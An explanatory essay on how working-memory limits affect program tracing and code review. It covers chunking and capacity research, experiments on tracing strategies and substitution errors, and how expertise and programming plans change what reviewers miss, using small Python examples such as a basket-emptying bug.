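# Working-memory limits in program comprehension and bugs that require tracing across components

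## Tracing code in the head and two ways to miss a bug

Program comprehension means working out what software does by reading its code. Programmers do this when they repair or extend someone else's code, and when they check a colleague's work for bugs. To check a program, they have to simulate parts of it mentally, using working memory, the short-term store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. Working memory holds only a few items at once, so even careful readers who know the programming language and the subject well can still miss some bugs that they can find only by combining several facts from different parts of the code. The same limits apply when people check code written by an AI system.

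### What a reviewer has to follow

A program is a text of instructions for a computer. Programmers keep the text in files, and a large program may run to thousands of them. Most of the instructions sit inside functions, which are named pieces of code that take some inputs, carry out a few steps and usually return a result. A variable is a name that stands for a value, and the value can change while the program runs. Here is a short function in the language Python:

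```
def f(x):
    y = x + 3
    x = y * 2
    return x - y
```

The variable `x` holds the input. If the input is 1, the first step sets `y` to 4, the second changes `x` to 8, and the function returns 8 − 4 = 4. At every moment of the run, the program has a state, which is the values of all its variables and the computer's position in the code. Just before the last line runs, the state is `x` = 8 and `y` = 4.

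Data flow is the route a value takes from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) explains the idea with a recipe for spaghetti carbonara. The recipe can be described as a sequence of actions: heat the water, start the noodles, grate the cheese. It can also be described by following the cheese, which comes out of the refrigerator, goes through the grater and then splits, half to the table and half into the egg mixture. Program text resembles the sequence of actions, so a reader has to recover the data flow by looking for repeated uses of a name, and the name may change when a value passes from one function to another.

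In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer typically sees the added and removed lines with a little surrounding code, and can open other files if they seem relevant.

### Tracing and comprehension

Tracing means simulating a program step by step in the head on concrete inputs, such as working out that the function above returns 4 for the input 1. Comprehension covers the wider question of what the function returns for any input. Here the answer is `x` + 3, since `y` is `x` + 3 and the function subtracts `y` from twice `y`. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) makes the same distinction and cites research suggesting that the two skills are related. Students who traced programs correctly did better on comprehension questions, and expert programmers resort to tracing when code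 does not resemble a pattern they know.

Tracing code strains memory because the program's text doesn't show the current values of its variables. Crichton and colleagues, who ran experiments to measure how much state people can hold while tracing, contrast this with cooking, where a cook who loses track can look at the kitchen counter to see which ingredients remain. In the function above, the reader can see the instruction `x = y * 2` but must remember or recompute its result, 8.

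### Seven items or four chunks

Psychologists have produced two well-known figures for the size of this store. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. In one of the experiments he reviewed, people who listened to a list could repeat back about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable English words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, the span for words should have been only two or three. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks. A chunk is several items that a person's knowledge lets them hold in working memory as one.

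Miller demonstrated this with the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110, far too many to repeat after a single presentation. A person who has learned to rename each group of three as an ordinary digit needs to remember only 504716. Sidney Smith, the psychologist who ran the experiment, drilled himself in such schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Miller suspected that the appearance of the number seven in several kinds of experiment was a coincidence.

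Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and arrived at about four chunks. This lower figure applies when the experimenter prevents rehearsal (silent repetition) and chunking. In Cowan's example, someone who recalls a list of eight items may be rehearsing five and holding only three in the focus of attention. Experimenters can block rehearsal by having people repeat an irrelevant word throughout, and can make chunking difficult by presenting too many items at once or by using the same few items on every trial. Under these conditions, averages lie between three and five chunks, and individuals range from two to six.

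The string "fbicbsibmirs" illustrates how the two ways of counting fit together. Its twelve letters are too many for most people to hold, but anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember. The size of the chunks seems to matter little once rehearsal is impossible. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people recalled about three chunks under this condition, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

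Researchers still disagree about whether the limit is closer to four or seven. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan counted only the things people remember and left out the attention they spend on carrying out a procedure. He thought that including this attention would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's own tasks gave people enough time to rehearse or chunk. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task from each camp and found some support for both. Longer viewing raised the estimate on Cowan's kind of task, probably through chunking. But the task from Pascual-Leone's camp still gave an estimate one unit higher than the brief version of Cowan's, and they concluded that an operation takes up one unit in Cowan's task.

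If that is right, it is a problem for tracing, which consists of performing operations on the values one is trying to remember. Cowan excluded tasks of this mixed kind from his review because they load memory with intermediate results and remain difficult even with three items. He also excluded tasks in which the material stays visible, as code does during review. Memory span also varies with the kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits and close to six for concrete words, but only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. Neither figure can therefore be read as the number of variables a programmer can track, but both indicate that the store is small and that what fits into it depends on what the reader already knows.

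### Reading from the top and from the bottom

Programmers do not rely on tracing alone. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of how people come to understand code. The models differ mainly in the direction in which understanding proceeds.

In top-down reading, the programmer starts with an expectation about what the program is for and looks for code that confirms it. A function named `Sort`, or a loop that swaps two values, suggests that the code sorts something, and the reader may accept that without checking every line. In bottom-up reading, the programmer starts with individual lines, groups a few of them into a block, and gives the block a label such as "adds up the orders". The programmer then groups the labelled blocks in the same way and works out the purpose of the program last.

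Pennington's evidence favours the bottom-up account for code that is new to the reader. She tested 80 professional programmers on short pieces of code, and had another 40 study and modify longer programs. They first understood a program as a sequence of steps, and their grasp of its goals tended to come later and to depend on the task. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed programmers switching to top-down reading when they recognised a familiar cue, and returning to the individual lines when a passage was unfamiliar. When they wrote, it was unclear how far these findings applied to commercial software, because most of the experiments in their survey used programs of fewer than 900 lines and only one used a program of more than 40,000.

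Both ways of reading reduce the load on working memory by replacing detail with an expectation or a label. The reader can then miss a bug that depends on that detail.

### Two ways to miss a bug

Two invented bugs in an online shop's program illustrate two ways a reviewer can miss an error. In the first, the shop adds 20 per cent tax to every price, although children's shoes are tax-free in the country where it sells. The line that adds the tax is short and its arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who has never heard of the exemption will approve it no matter how long they study it. Once a colleague mentions the exemption, the error is obvious. This is a knowledge failure, a missed error that the reviewer would have caught with one more piece of information.

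The other bug concerns a basket, which is a list of prices:

```
# in the file payment.py
def charge(basket):
    total = sum(basket)
    basket.clear()
    return total

# in the file orders.py
def finish_order(basket):
    total = charge(basket)
    send_receipt(basket, total)
```

The function `charge` adds up the prices and then empties the list so that the customer can start again. The function `send_receipt`, in a third file, prints one line for each price in the basket. By the time it runs, the basket is empty. The customer pays the right amount but gets a receipt that shows the total and no purchases.

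To see this, a reviewer has to combine four facts: `charge` empties the basket, `finish_order` passes the same list to both functions, `charge` runs first, and `send_receipt` reads the list. A reviewer could read all three functions, explain each one correctly and still approve the change. That would be a depth failure, a missed error whose relevant facts the reviewer knew or had in view but did not combine. This can happen because the name `charge` suggests a function that takes payment, and a reader who thinks of it only that way has no reason to remember that it also empties a list.

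*Decoding your confusion while coding*, the opening chapter of Felienne Hermans's *The Programmer's Brain* (Manning), draws a similar distinction. Hermans identifies three causes of confusion: lack of knowledge, lack of information and lack of processing power. A knowledge failure can come from either of the first two, since the reviewer may never have learned the relevant rule or opened the relevant file. A depth failure corresponds to a lack of processing power, though the reviewer may not feel confused.

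The classification depends on the reviewer as well as the bug. In Python, a function that is passed a list receives the list itself, not a copy. A reviewer who believes that `charge` receives a copy will think the code is fine, and for that reviewer, missing the bug that empties the receipt is a knowledge failure.

Many missed bugs have more ordinary causes. Reviewers skim when they are in a hurry, lose attention, or approve a trusted colleague's code without checking it closely. Afterwards these cases can look like depth failures, because the reviewer had all the relevant code on the screen and still approved it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what the reviewer did, so it helps to record the time spent on each file and to ask afterwards what `charge` does to the basket. If the reviewer can answer, they had the fact and did not use it; otherwise, they may never have read the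 line.

### Facts to combine and search space

Two informal measures make it easier to compare bugs that strain working memory. Neither comes from the research literature.

"Facts to combine" is the number of separate facts about the program that a reader must hold in mind at once to see the error. The empty receipt bug requires four. The tax bug requires two, the line that taxes everything and the rule that exempts shoes, and is difficult for a different reason.

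Search space is the number of combinations of facts that a reviewer would have to consider to find the right one. If a reviewer has learned *n* facts about a program and the bug involves *k* of them, there are *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) combinations. With 50 facts, there are 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four. No reviewer checks every combination, and someone who thinks to ask "what else changes this basket?" can ignore nearly all of them, so the formula gives an upper limit for a search without any clues.

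A bug can score high on one measure and low on the other. A reader tracing a tangled ten-line calculation may have to hold six facts in mind, but has only those ten lines to search. Two contradictory settings among 2,000 involve only two facts, but they are one of about two million possible pairs. The calculation strains working memory directly, while finding the settings mostly takes time and a good guess about where to start.

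Counting facts is also less exact than it sounds, because the count depends on how the reader groups them into chunks. A programmer who has seen the empty receipt before may remember that charging a basket makes it unusable for later steps. That chunk covers both the emptying and the order of the steps, so the programmer holds three things in mind instead of four.

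## How much program state a person can hold while tracing

Crichton and colleagues begin their paper with a short Python program in which one call to a function contains another call to the same function. Here it is with one sum changed:

```
def f(x, r, q):
    return r - q + x

q = 2 + 3
e = 8 - q
print(f(q, e, f(3, 5, e)))
```

The first two lines define `f`, which takes three inputs named `x`, `r` and `q`, in that order. The last line calls `f` with `q`, `e` and the result of calling `f` with 3, 5 and `e`. Python has to finish this inner call before running the outer one. The table traces the run for a reader who never looks back at the code.

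| Step | Result | What the reader holds | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| `q = 2 + 3` | 5 | `q` = 5 | 1 |
| `e = 8 - q` | 3 | `q` = 5, `e` = 3 | 2 |
| Read the outer call | It needs a third input | `q` = 5, `e` = 3, the place to return to | 3 |
| Enter the inner call | `f` receives 3, 5 and 3 | The same three items, and inside `f`: `x` = 3, `r` = 5, `q` = 3 | 6 |
| Finish the inner call | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | `q` = 5, `e` = 3, the place to return to, the result 5 | 4 |
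| Enter the outer call | `f` receives 5, 3 and 5 | `x` = 5, `r` = 3, `q` = 5 | 3 |
| Finish the outer call | 3 − 5 + 5 = 3 | The answer, 3 | 1 |

The program prints 3. During the inner call, the reader has to hold six items in mind, the most at any point. Two of them are named `q`, because `f` has its own `q`, separate from the one outside it. A reader who uses the outer `q` by mistake gets 5 − 5 + 3 = 3 from the inner call and then 3 − 3 + 5 = 5 from the outer one, and concludes that the program prints 5.

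### Recall with and without arithmetic

To find out how much program state people can hold while tracing, Crichton and colleagues ran four experiments, each with 15 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to pass a short Python test, and the researchers asked them not to write anything down.

One experiment tested how many variable values people could remember when they had nothing to calculate. Participants saw ten lines such as `x = 4`, each for two seconds, and then typed the value of every variable. The prompts came in random order because some people in a pilot study had memorised the names and values as two separate lists. On average, participants recalled 6.5 values when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns such as `tax` or `cherries`, a difference that could easily be due to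 chance. Scores varied far more between individuals, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or better with both kinds of name.

The researchers had expected about five, the usual result in earlier experiments with pairs of words. They think their figure was higher because they gave people no distracting task before the recall test. Participants could rehearse, so the result is closer to Miller's seven than to Cowan's four. The experiment also ran online, so the researchers had to trust people not to take notes.

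Another experiment added arithmetic. Participants worked through an 11-line program but saw only one line at a time. The first might be `x = 3 + 4`, and once they typed 7, another line replaced it, such as `t = x - 1`. Every line introduced a new variable, and the trial ended at the first wrong answer. The researchers excluded one person who usually failed on the first line. The other 14 failed at line 7.9 on average, counting a perfect run as line 12.

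Crichton and colleagues estimate capacity by subtracting two from the number of the line where a person fails. Someone who fails at line 8 has seven earlier variables to remember and, unless the mistake was in the arithmetic, has forgotten at least one of them, which leaves six. By this measure, the average capacity was 5.9 variables, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.5 in the recall experiment. They conclude that single-digit arithmetic does not reduce capacity.

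That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The groups had 14 and 15 people, so the comparison could have missed a real reduction, and a drop of 0.6 is compatible with Morra and colleagues' suggestion that an operation takes up one unit of memory. Subtracting two is also a rough conversion, because a person can get past a line after forgetting the earlier variables it doesn't use, and an arithmetic mistake ends the trial even for someone who remembers every value.

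### Forgetting a value and swapping two

Participants in the arithmetic experiment gave 101 wrong answers, and Crichton and colleagues checked whether a mix-up between variables could explain each one. Suppose `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, and the line to evaluate is `x - b`. The right answer is −6. A person who types 1 has probably used the value of `t` in place of `b`, since 7 − 6 = 1. The researchers counted 53 of these substitution errors and classed the other 48 as calculation errors. Calculation errors tended to come earlier (median line 3.5) than substitution errors (median line 7).

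A person tracing a program has to remember which value belongs to which variable, so they can remember all the names and all the values and still swap two of the values. A reader who forgets a value usually notices and can look it up again, but one who swaps two values has no reason to check, because the value they recall does occur in the program. A code reviewer who forgets a value mostly loses time, while one who swaps two can mistake faulty code for correct code.

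The experiment probably overstates how much more common swaps become later in a program. With three variables, using the wrong one in a subtraction can give at most two wrong answers, but with seven it can give ten. A plain arithmetic slip on a late line is therefore more likely to match one of those answers and count as a swap. Even so, Campbell and Charness (1990), whose work Crichton and colleagues describe, found the same kind of error in a different task. They had people memorise an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers, and most of the errors were memory failures in which people used one intermediate result in place of another.

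Graham Hitch's 1978 work on mental addition suggests when a person tracing a program is likely to forget a value. To add 138 and 326, most people start with 8 + 6 = 14. They then have to remember the 4 for the final answer, 464, while they add the tens and hundreds. In the mathematical model Hitch fitted to people's errors, the probability of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since. In a simple version, the person has the same probability of retaining the result through each further calculation. If that probability were 0.9 (an invented figure), the person would have a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of still remembering the value after three more calculations, and a 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, chance after seven.

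*The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch et al., 2024) still gives mental arithmetic as an example of a task that relies on temporary storage. It is less certain whether the calculations themselves cause forgetting. *The effect of processing load on loss of information* explains that the passage of time, the events that fill it and the amount of processing usually increase together, so their effects are hard to separate.

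If Hitch's model carries over to code, values that a program sets early and uses late are the most likely to be forgotten. Crichton and colleagues recommend defining a variable as close as possible to where the program uses it. They also checked every function in Python's standard library and found that, in some functions, up to 18 variables were set and still needed at the same time.

### Starting at the top or at the result

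When the whole program is visible, a reader can choose the order in which to trace it. Here is a program of the kind that Crichton and colleagues used to study this choice:

```
a = 7
b = 1
c = a - b
d = 5
e = 3
g = d + e
h = g - c
```

The task is to find `h`. A linear tracer starts at the top, as the computer does, and has worked out six values by the time they reach the last line. That line uses only two of them, `g` = 8 and `c` = 6, but a linear tracer may not know that beforehand. An on-demand tracer starts with `h = g - c` and looks up only the missing values, beginning with `g`, which depends on `d` and `e`. After finding that `g` is 8, this reader must remember that it was needed for `h` and that they still have to find `c`.

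The researchers blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer to record what people looked at and when. They left out three participants who got fewer than a fifth of the answers right. The remaining 12 traced on demand in 55 per cent of trials and linearly in the rest, and nine of them kept to one strategy at least 70 per cent of the time.

On-demand tracers went back to each line 1.37 more times, on average, than linear tracers did. They returned mainly to lines that combine two variables, such as `g = d + e`. Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as signs of forgetting. One participant read `b = o + s`, looked up `o`, and then had to reread that line before looking up `s`, apparently having forgotten what else `b` needed. The researchers conclude that remembering one's route through a program is harder than remembering values. However, people may also go back because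 rereading a line takes less effort than memorising it, so the number of returns does not measure forgetting alone.

Two other results fit the theory poorly. Linear tracers, too, returned more often to the lines that combine variables, although the researchers had predicted from Hitch's model that they would mostly lose the constants at the start of the program. Varying the distance between the line that sets a variable and the line that uses it made no significant difference to the number of returns. The advice to keep these lines close together may still be right for long functions, but the experiment, which used seven-line programs, did not support it.

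On-demand tracing has another risk when values can change. In the online shop's program, a reviewer who wants to know what `send_receipt` will print might look up where the basket came from, find a list of prices, and miss the intervening call to `charge`, which empties the basket.

### Calls inside calls

On-demand tracing and the inner call to `f` are difficult because both require the reader to set aside a goal and its partial results, work on another goal, and then resume the first. Each level of nesting adds another unfinished goal.

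Crichton and colleagues cite three studies that link this arrangement to memory errors. Anderson and Jeffries (1985) studied beginners in Lisp, a programming language whose expressions are written as nested brackets. Students made more errors that looked like losses from working memory, which the paper's title describes as "undetected", when the expressions were more deeply nested. Students solving multi-step geometry problems made most of their errors while working out an angle that they needed only to find another. Algebra students who had to multiply out two brackets most often went wrong on the second, when they also had to remember the result of the first.

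Nesting should therefore cause trouble in programs made of several functions. Crichton and colleagues tested this by turning each calculation into a function. The function names appeared in random order, and participants clicked on them to see the code for one function at a time. This resembles code review more than the other experiments do, because reviewers often have to open a function's code separately. The researchers expected most people to start with the function that gives the final answer and open the others as needed, but the 14 participants in the analysis started elsewhere in 54 per cent of trials. Many seemed to click through all the functions, remember what they could and put the answer together at the end.

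This time, the two groups returned to functions about equally often. The researchers take this to mean that functions make linear tracing harder. In a program without functions, a person reading from top to bottom always knows each value before needing it, which isn't guaranteed when the pieces come in random order. But the researchers classed a trial as linear whenever a person first opened any function other than the final one, so the label covers both people with a plan and people clicking at random.

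### From single digits to ordinary programs

The number of variables a person can hold may be quite different from six or seven in ordinary programs, which are probably harder to trace than the ones in these experiments. The values there were single digits, and a variable that contains a list of three numbers probably takes up more of the reader's memory. The variables also never changed once set. When a variable does change, the reader has to replace the old value with the new one and may later recall the old one by mistake.

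Other features of ordinary code help. Its variables usually have names that suggest what they contain, and a programmer may recognise a familiar pattern and not need to trace it. Values of different kinds, such as a customer's name and a price, may also be harder to confuse. Crichton and colleagues mention most of these limits. The samples were also small, and across three of the experiments the researchers removed five people who had done very badly, which would tend to raise the averages.

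Brain scans can help show whether reading code depends on the same general resources as other memory tasks. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 people while they predicted the output of short Python programs, and another 19 who did the same with ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. Both groups also solved equivalent problems written as ordinary sentences. The researchers focused on a network of areas at the front and top of the brain that becomes active in many kinds of demanding task, which they located in each person with a test of memory for the positions of squares.

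This network responded strongly to code in both languages, and more strongly than to the same problems written as sentences. Language areas responded less to code than to sentences, and no more to ScratchJr code than to meaningless words. No part of the general network was specialised for code. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* describes a similar result for 15 people with at least five years of programming experience, whose brain activity while reading code overlapped with their activity during logic problems. These studies make it more reasonable to apply general findings about working memory to programming. They don't measure how many values a programmer can hold in mind, and Ivanova and colleagues tested only short pieces of code.

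In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) studied which properties of a program go with a heavier mental load. They scanned the brains of 19 students who tried to work out what 16 short Java programs would print, with up to a minute for each program. The programs had loops and changing variables, which the experiments by Crichton and colleagues lacked. The students got 72 per cent of the answers right. The researchers compared the scans and answers with 41 measures of complexity, including the size of the program's vocabulary (the symbols it uses), the number of data-flow dependencies, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code and is common in commercial tools.

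Activity in a brain area associated with attention and working memory correlated with vocabulary size (0.38) and data flow (0.32), but hardly at all with cyclomatic complexity (0.04). The share of correct answers followed the same pattern. All the participants solved "hurricane check", which has a cyclomatic complexity of 7 and a data-flow score of 13. Only 47 per cent solved a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which has a lower cyclomatic complexity of 5 but a data-flow score of 33.

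A program that sorts four numbers had the highest data-flow score, 61, yet 79 per cent of participants got it right. They may have recognised a repeated pattern of exchanges and treated each exchange as one chunk. Peitek and colleagues could not fully separate data flow from program length, since longer programs tended to have more data flow. The highest cyclomatic complexity in the set was only 8, and simpler measures such as the depth of loops did better, so the results do not show that branches make code no harder to understand. After the scan, participants sorted the programs by how complex they had found them, and the ones they judged hardest were mostly the ones that people had got wrong. This does not mean they knew which of their own answers were wrong.

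### Writing the state down

If tracing fails because people cannot remember the state, writing it down should help. *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems* (Cunningham, Blanchard and colleagues, 2017) examined what students in an introductory Python course wrote on the scratch paper they were given. In a sample of 65 students, those who listed the successive values of a variable were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for those who wrote nothing. An earlier international study by Lister and colleagues (2004) found corresponding rates of 75 and 50 per cent.

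The differences were largest for a question that asks for the final values of `a` and `b`. Here is an equivalent version:

```
a = 10
b = 3
t = 0
for i in [1, 2, 3]:
    t = a
    a = b + i
    b = t - i
```

The loop runs three times, with `i` equal to 1, 2 and 3, and each pass changes all three of the other variables. The values of `a` and `b` are 4 and 9 after the first pass, 11 and 2 after the second, and 5 and 8 at the end. Almost 95 per cent of the 135 students in the full study wrote something down for this question, compared with 44 per cent for a question in which only one variable changed. The most common method was to write out each variable and its new value on every pass, and 82 per cent of the 77 students who used it answered correctly. Three of the eight students who wrote no trace answered correctly, as did only one of the 11 whose traces were incomplete.

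These figures don't show that writing caused the better results. A student who doesn't understand loops cannot write a complete trace, so the students who wrote good traces may simply have known more. Cunningham and colleagues also found that students who used the paper when correcting a faulty program scored lower than those who did not (46 against 69 per cent). But few students used paper for that task, and none of them wrote a trace, so this result provides little evidence on whether tracing on paper helps people find bugs.

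An experiment by Xie, Nelson and Ko (2018), in *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing*, comes closer to showing a cause. In a lesson of five to ten minutes, they taught 13 beginners to trace Java programs line by line and keep a table of names and values on paper. A comparison group of 11 used their own methods. The students who had the lesson were taught to cross out a value when it changed and start a new table for every function call. For the program that calls `f` inside `f`, this puts the two variables named `q` in separate tables, which makes them much harder to confuse.

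The students who had learned the method scored 30.0 out of 36 on average, and the others 24.6. The clearest gain came on a problem with several variables and nested conditions. One student said that he "didn't have to keep thinking about values because they were on paper". But the evidence is weak. The difference was only just significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.049), and a two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.1. Cancellations had also left slightly more experienced students in the group that learned the method. Xie and colleagues taught students both to go line by line and to use a table, so the benefit may have come from going line by line and not from the table.

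A table of values cannot help with code the reader decides not to trace. Among the students who had learned the method, the lowest scorer traced the first call to a function correctly and saw that it printed nothing. He assumed the next call would also print nothing and skipped it, but that call had different inputs and printed something.

Running the program is another way to avoid holding its state in one's head. Hassan and Zilles (2022), in *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution*, interviewed students who traced a program mentally and then ran it, and analysed ten interviews in which relevant errors came up. Students who had the order of the steps right but a value wrong could correct the error once they saw the correct output. Seeing the output was not enough for students who wrongly thought that a function continues after a `return` statement,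 but some of them understood the mistake once they used a debugger, which runs a program one line at a time and shows the values. When a misunderstanding did not affect the answer, none of the students corrected it, either by running the program or by using the debugger.

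## What expertise changes and what it leaves unchanged

Working memory holds only a few chunks, but a reader's knowledge determines how much each chunk contains. This complicates the idea of a depth failure. If an experienced programmer can hold a whole passage of code as one chunk, a reviewer who fails to combine the relevant facts may simply have learned too few patterns, and more experience would solve the problem. Research on expert programmers partly supports this argument. Experts take in familiar code in larger pieces than beginners, but much of their advantage depends on the code resembling something they already know.

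### Five lines or one chunk

This function finds the highest price in a list:

```
def highest(prices):
    largest = prices[0]
    for p in prices:
        if p > largest:
            largest = p
    return largest
```

A beginner has to take in the five lines of the body separately: `largest` starts as the first price, the loop goes through the prices one at a time, it compares each price with `largest`, a higher price replaces the old value, and the function returns the final value. An expert recognises the loop and remembers only that the function returns the maximum. This leaves room in working memory for other facts, such as what the rest of the program does with the result.

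Researchers call a recurring pattern in programs a plan. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, define plans as general knowledge about the typical sequences of steps in programs. One example is the running-total loop, which reads in values and adds each one to a sum. Another is the skip guard, a condition that keeps an unwanted value out of the main calculation. They compare variables to actors, who play different roles. A programmer sees a counter in `count = count + 1` and a running total in `total = total + number`, even though both are additions.

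Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, add that experts know "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for combining plans into a program. For example, a variable named `largest` should contain the largest value. Two experiments supported their view that experts use both plans and these rules.

As with any label, a reader may remember the plan but forget the details. *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (LaToza, Garlan and colleagues, 2007) cites research by Françoise Détienne in which programmers who had read a loop sometimes recalled its variable as `i` when it was `j`. An expert who skims `highest` could make a more serious mistake of the same kind. If the condition were `p < largest`, the function would return the lowest price, but a reader who had recognised "find the maximum" might not notice.

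### When code breaks the conventions

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold tested what happens when a program solves a familiar problem in an unusual way. They gave students with at least two semesters of programming a short program with one line missing, and asked them to fill it in without telling them what the program was for. Half the students got a conventional program and half an unconventional one. Both versions calculate the average of the numbers a user types, and stop when the user types 99999. Here is the unconventional one, translated from the language Pascal into Python:

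```
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    number = read_number()
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
```

In the conventional version, `total` starts at 0 and a guard keeps the program from adding or counting the final 99999. The version above has no guard, so it adds and counts 99999 like any other number. It compensates by starting `total` at −99999, which means `count` has to start at −1. If the user types 4, 6 and 99999, the total is 10 and the count is 2, which gives the correct average of 5. If `count` started at 0, it would reach 3 and the average would be 3.33.

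Of the 47 students who got the conventional program, 37 filled in the line correctly, compared with three of the 44 who got the unconventional program. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of this result, but the results table and the rest of the argument match the direction given here.) Most of the wrong answers were probably 0, the usual starting value for a counter. The three students who were right took about 4.0 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 for those who were wrong. This difference would be expected if the three had traced the program instead of completing a familiar pattern, but three people are too few to establish that.

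The unconventional program is shorter and has less nesting, so it scores as easier on common measures of complexity. The students had all the information they needed on the page, and a reviewer with the same expectations could easily approve `count = 0`. The experiment shows that people with some training rely on conventions, but Soloway and colleagues did not include a group of beginners, so it doesn't show how much of an expert's advantage remains without those conventions.

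The best-known evidence on what expertise changes comes from chess. LaToza and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Chase and Simon, in which experts remembered realistic positions better than novices did but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Hambrick (1998) reports an estimate that chess masters can draw on as many as 100,000 familiar arrangements of pieces. If the experts had developed a larger working memory, they should have remembered the random positions better too.

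Davies (1992) pointed to evidence against the idea that programming skill increases working-memory capacity for programming in particular. When writing a program, experts jumped between plans more often than novices, who tended to work through one plan in order. Davies argued that if capacity grew with skill, experts should jump between plans less often than novices. Later work by Davies, which LaToza and colleagues cite, found that experts wrote down low-level information while novices wrote down higher-level information. Experts may keep the overall plan in their heads and write down the details that a chunk tends to lose.

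### Long-term working memory

Experts also seem to have more information available than a few large chunks can explain. Someone reading a technical article, for example, has to use information from earlier pages. Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) proposed that people working in a field they know well can use part of their long-term memory almost as if it were working memory. They called this part long-term working memory.

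Loterre, an online collection of scientific vocabularies, describes long-term working memory as having no capacity limit. A person holds only a cue in short-term memory, and the cue quickly and automatically brings back the stored information. This works only in familiar areas, such as diagnosis for a doctor or chess for a master. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson distinguish this store from short-term working memory, which still has a limited capacity.

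If the theory applies to code, it is the strongest reason to doubt that working memory limits what an expert reviewer can find. In the shop's program, an expert might read `charge` and store the fact that it empties the basket in long-term memory, with "basket" as the cue. They could then stop thinking about it until they reached `send_receipt(basket, total)`, where the word "basket" would remind them of it. They would never have to hold all four facts in working memory at once.

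This works only if the reviewer made that link while reading `charge`, before they had any reason to think emptying the list would matter. So an expert with good long-term working memory could still miss the bug.

Psychologists haven't settled how this kind of memory works. Delaney (2018) reviews a competing account, template theory, in which experts quickly store some kinds of information by filling slots in a pattern they already know. For `highest`, the slots might be the name of the list, the name of the variable and the direction of the comparison. Delaney finds shortcomings in both theories and thinks researchers still need models of long-term working memory that make adequate predictions. In both theories, experts can store information quickly only when it fits knowledge they already have.

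Knowledge of a subject may not make general ability irrelevant. For *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production*, Kellogg had 80 college students write about baseball and measured their verbal ability and their knowledge of the game. Each contributed independently to the quality of their writing. Kellogg took this as refuting one argument for the theory of long-term working memory, but not the theory as a whole.

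### Does knowledge replace capacity or depend on it?

In *Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers*, Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011) studied how these three are related. Sixty-five professionals spent two days on twelve Java programming tasks and completed a long questionnaire about their knowledge of the language. Some also took memory tests, which required them to memorise items such as letters while doing something else, such as checking sentences for errors.

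According to *What makes a great programmer?* (2011), a summary of the study, knowledge was the best predictor of skill, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Once the researchers accounted for knowledge, better working memory and longer experience added nothing to the prediction. Both seemed to matter by helping programmers build up their knowledge. In a model like this, the effect of memory on skill is the effect of memory on knowledge multiplied by the effect of knowledge on skill. If a programmer whose memory score was one standard deviation higher had 0.4 standard deviations more knowledge (an invented figure), their skill would be 0.4 × 0.77, or about 0.31 standard deviations, higher.

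One could conclude that knowledge replaces working-memory capacity, so that two programmers who know the same amount will do equally well even if one has a much better memory, or that capacity still matters a great deal, because people with more of it learn more from the same years of work. These conclusions are compatible, since the first concerns the task at hand and the second concerns the years of learning before it. But they suggest different expectations for unfamiliar code. If capacity stops mattering only because programmers can rely on knowledge instead, it should matter again when their knowledge doesn't fit the code.

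The study could not test this, and its finding about memory is weakly supported. More than half of the participants had no memory scores, so the analysis included at most 32 people and could easily have missed a small direct effect. Bergersen and Gustafsson also found that working memory and years of experience were associated, and speculated that people with poor working memory are more likely to leave the profession. If so, the remaining professionals would differ less in memory than the general population, and any effect would be harder to detect.

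Studies of learners support the idea that working-memory capacity helps to build knowledge. Shute, in *Who Is Likely to Acquire Programming Skills?*, studied 260 people who learned Pascal from a computerised tutor. A working-memory factor was among the predictors that together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in what they had learned. *Toward Finding and Supporting Struggling Students in a Programming Course* (2024) describes a less clear result by Prat and colleagues (2020). Programming skill was related either to general abilities, including working memory, or to language aptitude, depending on how the researchers measured skill.

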